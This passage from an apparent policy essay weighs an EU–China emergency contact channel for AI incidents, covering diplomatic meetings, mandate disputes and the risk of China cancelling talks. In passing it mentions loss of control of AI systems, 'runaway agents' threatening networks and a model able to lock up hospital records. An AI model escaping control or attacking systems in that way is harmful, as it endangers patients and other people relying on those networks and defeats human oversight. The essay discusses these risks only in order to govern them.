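China doesn't appear to have answered the proposal directly. The following day, Guo was asked about AI governance and possible talks with the United States, and said all parties should promote "open, inclusive" development, according to China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026). He had made similar statements over the previous week.

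Beijing had just helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, under an agreement that 29 countries signed in July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement refers to safe and fair AI and to international cooperation. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Kazakhstan's president signed the Nordic call and the country also joined the Shanghai organisation, so governments can support both.

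Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the EU would keep pursuing an international agreement despite American opposition, and called for more cooperation between national AI safety organisations, mitk.am reported. A body with inspectors that included both the United States and China would be much more useful than a channel between Brussels and Beijing, but it would take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, and it was not established until July 1957, even though Washington and Moscow both supported it.

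#### The Hangzhou round table

The September meeting in Hangzhou brought together the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, and its Chinese counterpart. Luka Bogdan, from the European committee, said people had to keep control of AI systems. According to 王, he warned that the consequences of losing control would be unforeseeable and very hard to manage.

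His remark addresses loss of control more clearly than anything published about the official EU–China meetings since 2023, and a Chinese state outlet printed it. But neither committee regulates AI developers or can guarantee a response when the other side calls. The round table could help by recommending a channel to people who can set one up.

### What EU leaders discussed in Dublin

The EU's national leaders met informally in Dublin on 13 November 2026 and heard from Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. The leaders' public remarks afterwards were mostly about money and industry. Von der Leyen talked about seven planned "gigafactories" for AI computing, for which the EU expects to mobilise about €30 billion, and António Costa wanted faster adoption of AI and fewer critical dependencies.

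The leaders did discuss safety. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). But neither Xinhua nor The Brussels Times mentions China in its account of the AI discussion. Xinhua tends to leave out criticism of China, so leaders may well have criticized China in private. But if they had proposed AI talks with Beijing, Xinhua would have had good reason to report it.

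The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. They could tell the Commission there whether they want a channel and what it may cover.

### Duplication, mandate and cancellation

Critics can reasonably say there are already too many meetings on AI. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, the Nordic governments agreed in July to explore "rules on collective governance" with China. A yearly EU–China conference on AI principles would duplicate these existing talks. A working arrangement between the AI Office and the CAC would not, because the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models belong to the Commission, and neither Finland nor the United States can exercise them.

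The objection about the Commission's mandate is stronger. The Commission can speak about models on the European market, but France's security services will decide what to disclose about the server in Shenzhen. Even an arrangement without legal force could cause a dispute within the EU. In 2016 the EU's top court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding agreement with Switzerland because the member states' ministers had not approved the signing.

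The obvious answer is to ask for that approval and keep the channel's role small. The AI Office would handle models and developers, and national cyber agencies would decide case by case whether to add what they knew about an attack. Some calls would be slow and incomplete, but a message that a Chinese model can lock up hospital records would still be useful without an intelligence assessment.

Beijing might also end a dedicated channel. It reportedly called off the digital dialogue in June 2026, and in July Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Finnish counterpart that the new trade consultations must not become a tool for one-sided pressure, according to 聯合新聞網's *王毅晤芬蘭總統 雙方冀深化綠色經濟與AI合作*. A channel that depended on annual ministerial meetings could easily end in the next dispute.

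An emergency contact run by staff doesn't need a minister to fly to Beijing every year, so it would take a worse quarrel to stop it than to stop annual ministerial talks. But China might still not answer. In August 2022 it suspended military and climate talks with the United States after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

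Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but only if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. China would also have more reason to answer a call about runaway agents that threatened its own networks than one about a balloon, but it might well not answer if it suspected that Europeans were about to accuse it of an attack.

A channel could also annoy Washington. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) describes reports in August 2026 that the US government planned to warn partners against joining AI initiatives it considered incompatible with its own. In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, and Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning responded by criticising "closed and exclusive" circles, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported. Europeans would be under pressure from both Washington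 and Beijing. An incident line modelled on America's own would be easier to defend than membership of the Shanghai organisation.

### When each side would be right

The sceptics would be right if the Commission could get what it needs without Beijing. It could if Chinese developers appointed European representatives, handed over test records when asked and fixed dangerous models quickly. The sceptics' case would also be stronger if Washington promised to pass on warnings about Chinese models within hours, or if China joined an international body that collected incident reports from everyone. If national governments refused to let the AI Office discuss cyber capabilities at all, officials would have almost nothing to talk about through the channel.

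The advocates would be right if many European companies came to depend on Chinese models and the models' developers cited Chinese law to avoid the Commission's questions. The channel would also need a Chinese partner with authority over those developers, because an arrangement with CnAISDA alone might produce good papers but would not get a model taken down.

The EU and China could test a dedicated channel with little effort. The Commission could propose exchanging contacts for a one-year trial, without joint principles or a summit ceremony. If the Chinese office missed two monthly test calls in a row without explanation, Europeans would know not to rely on it in an emergency.
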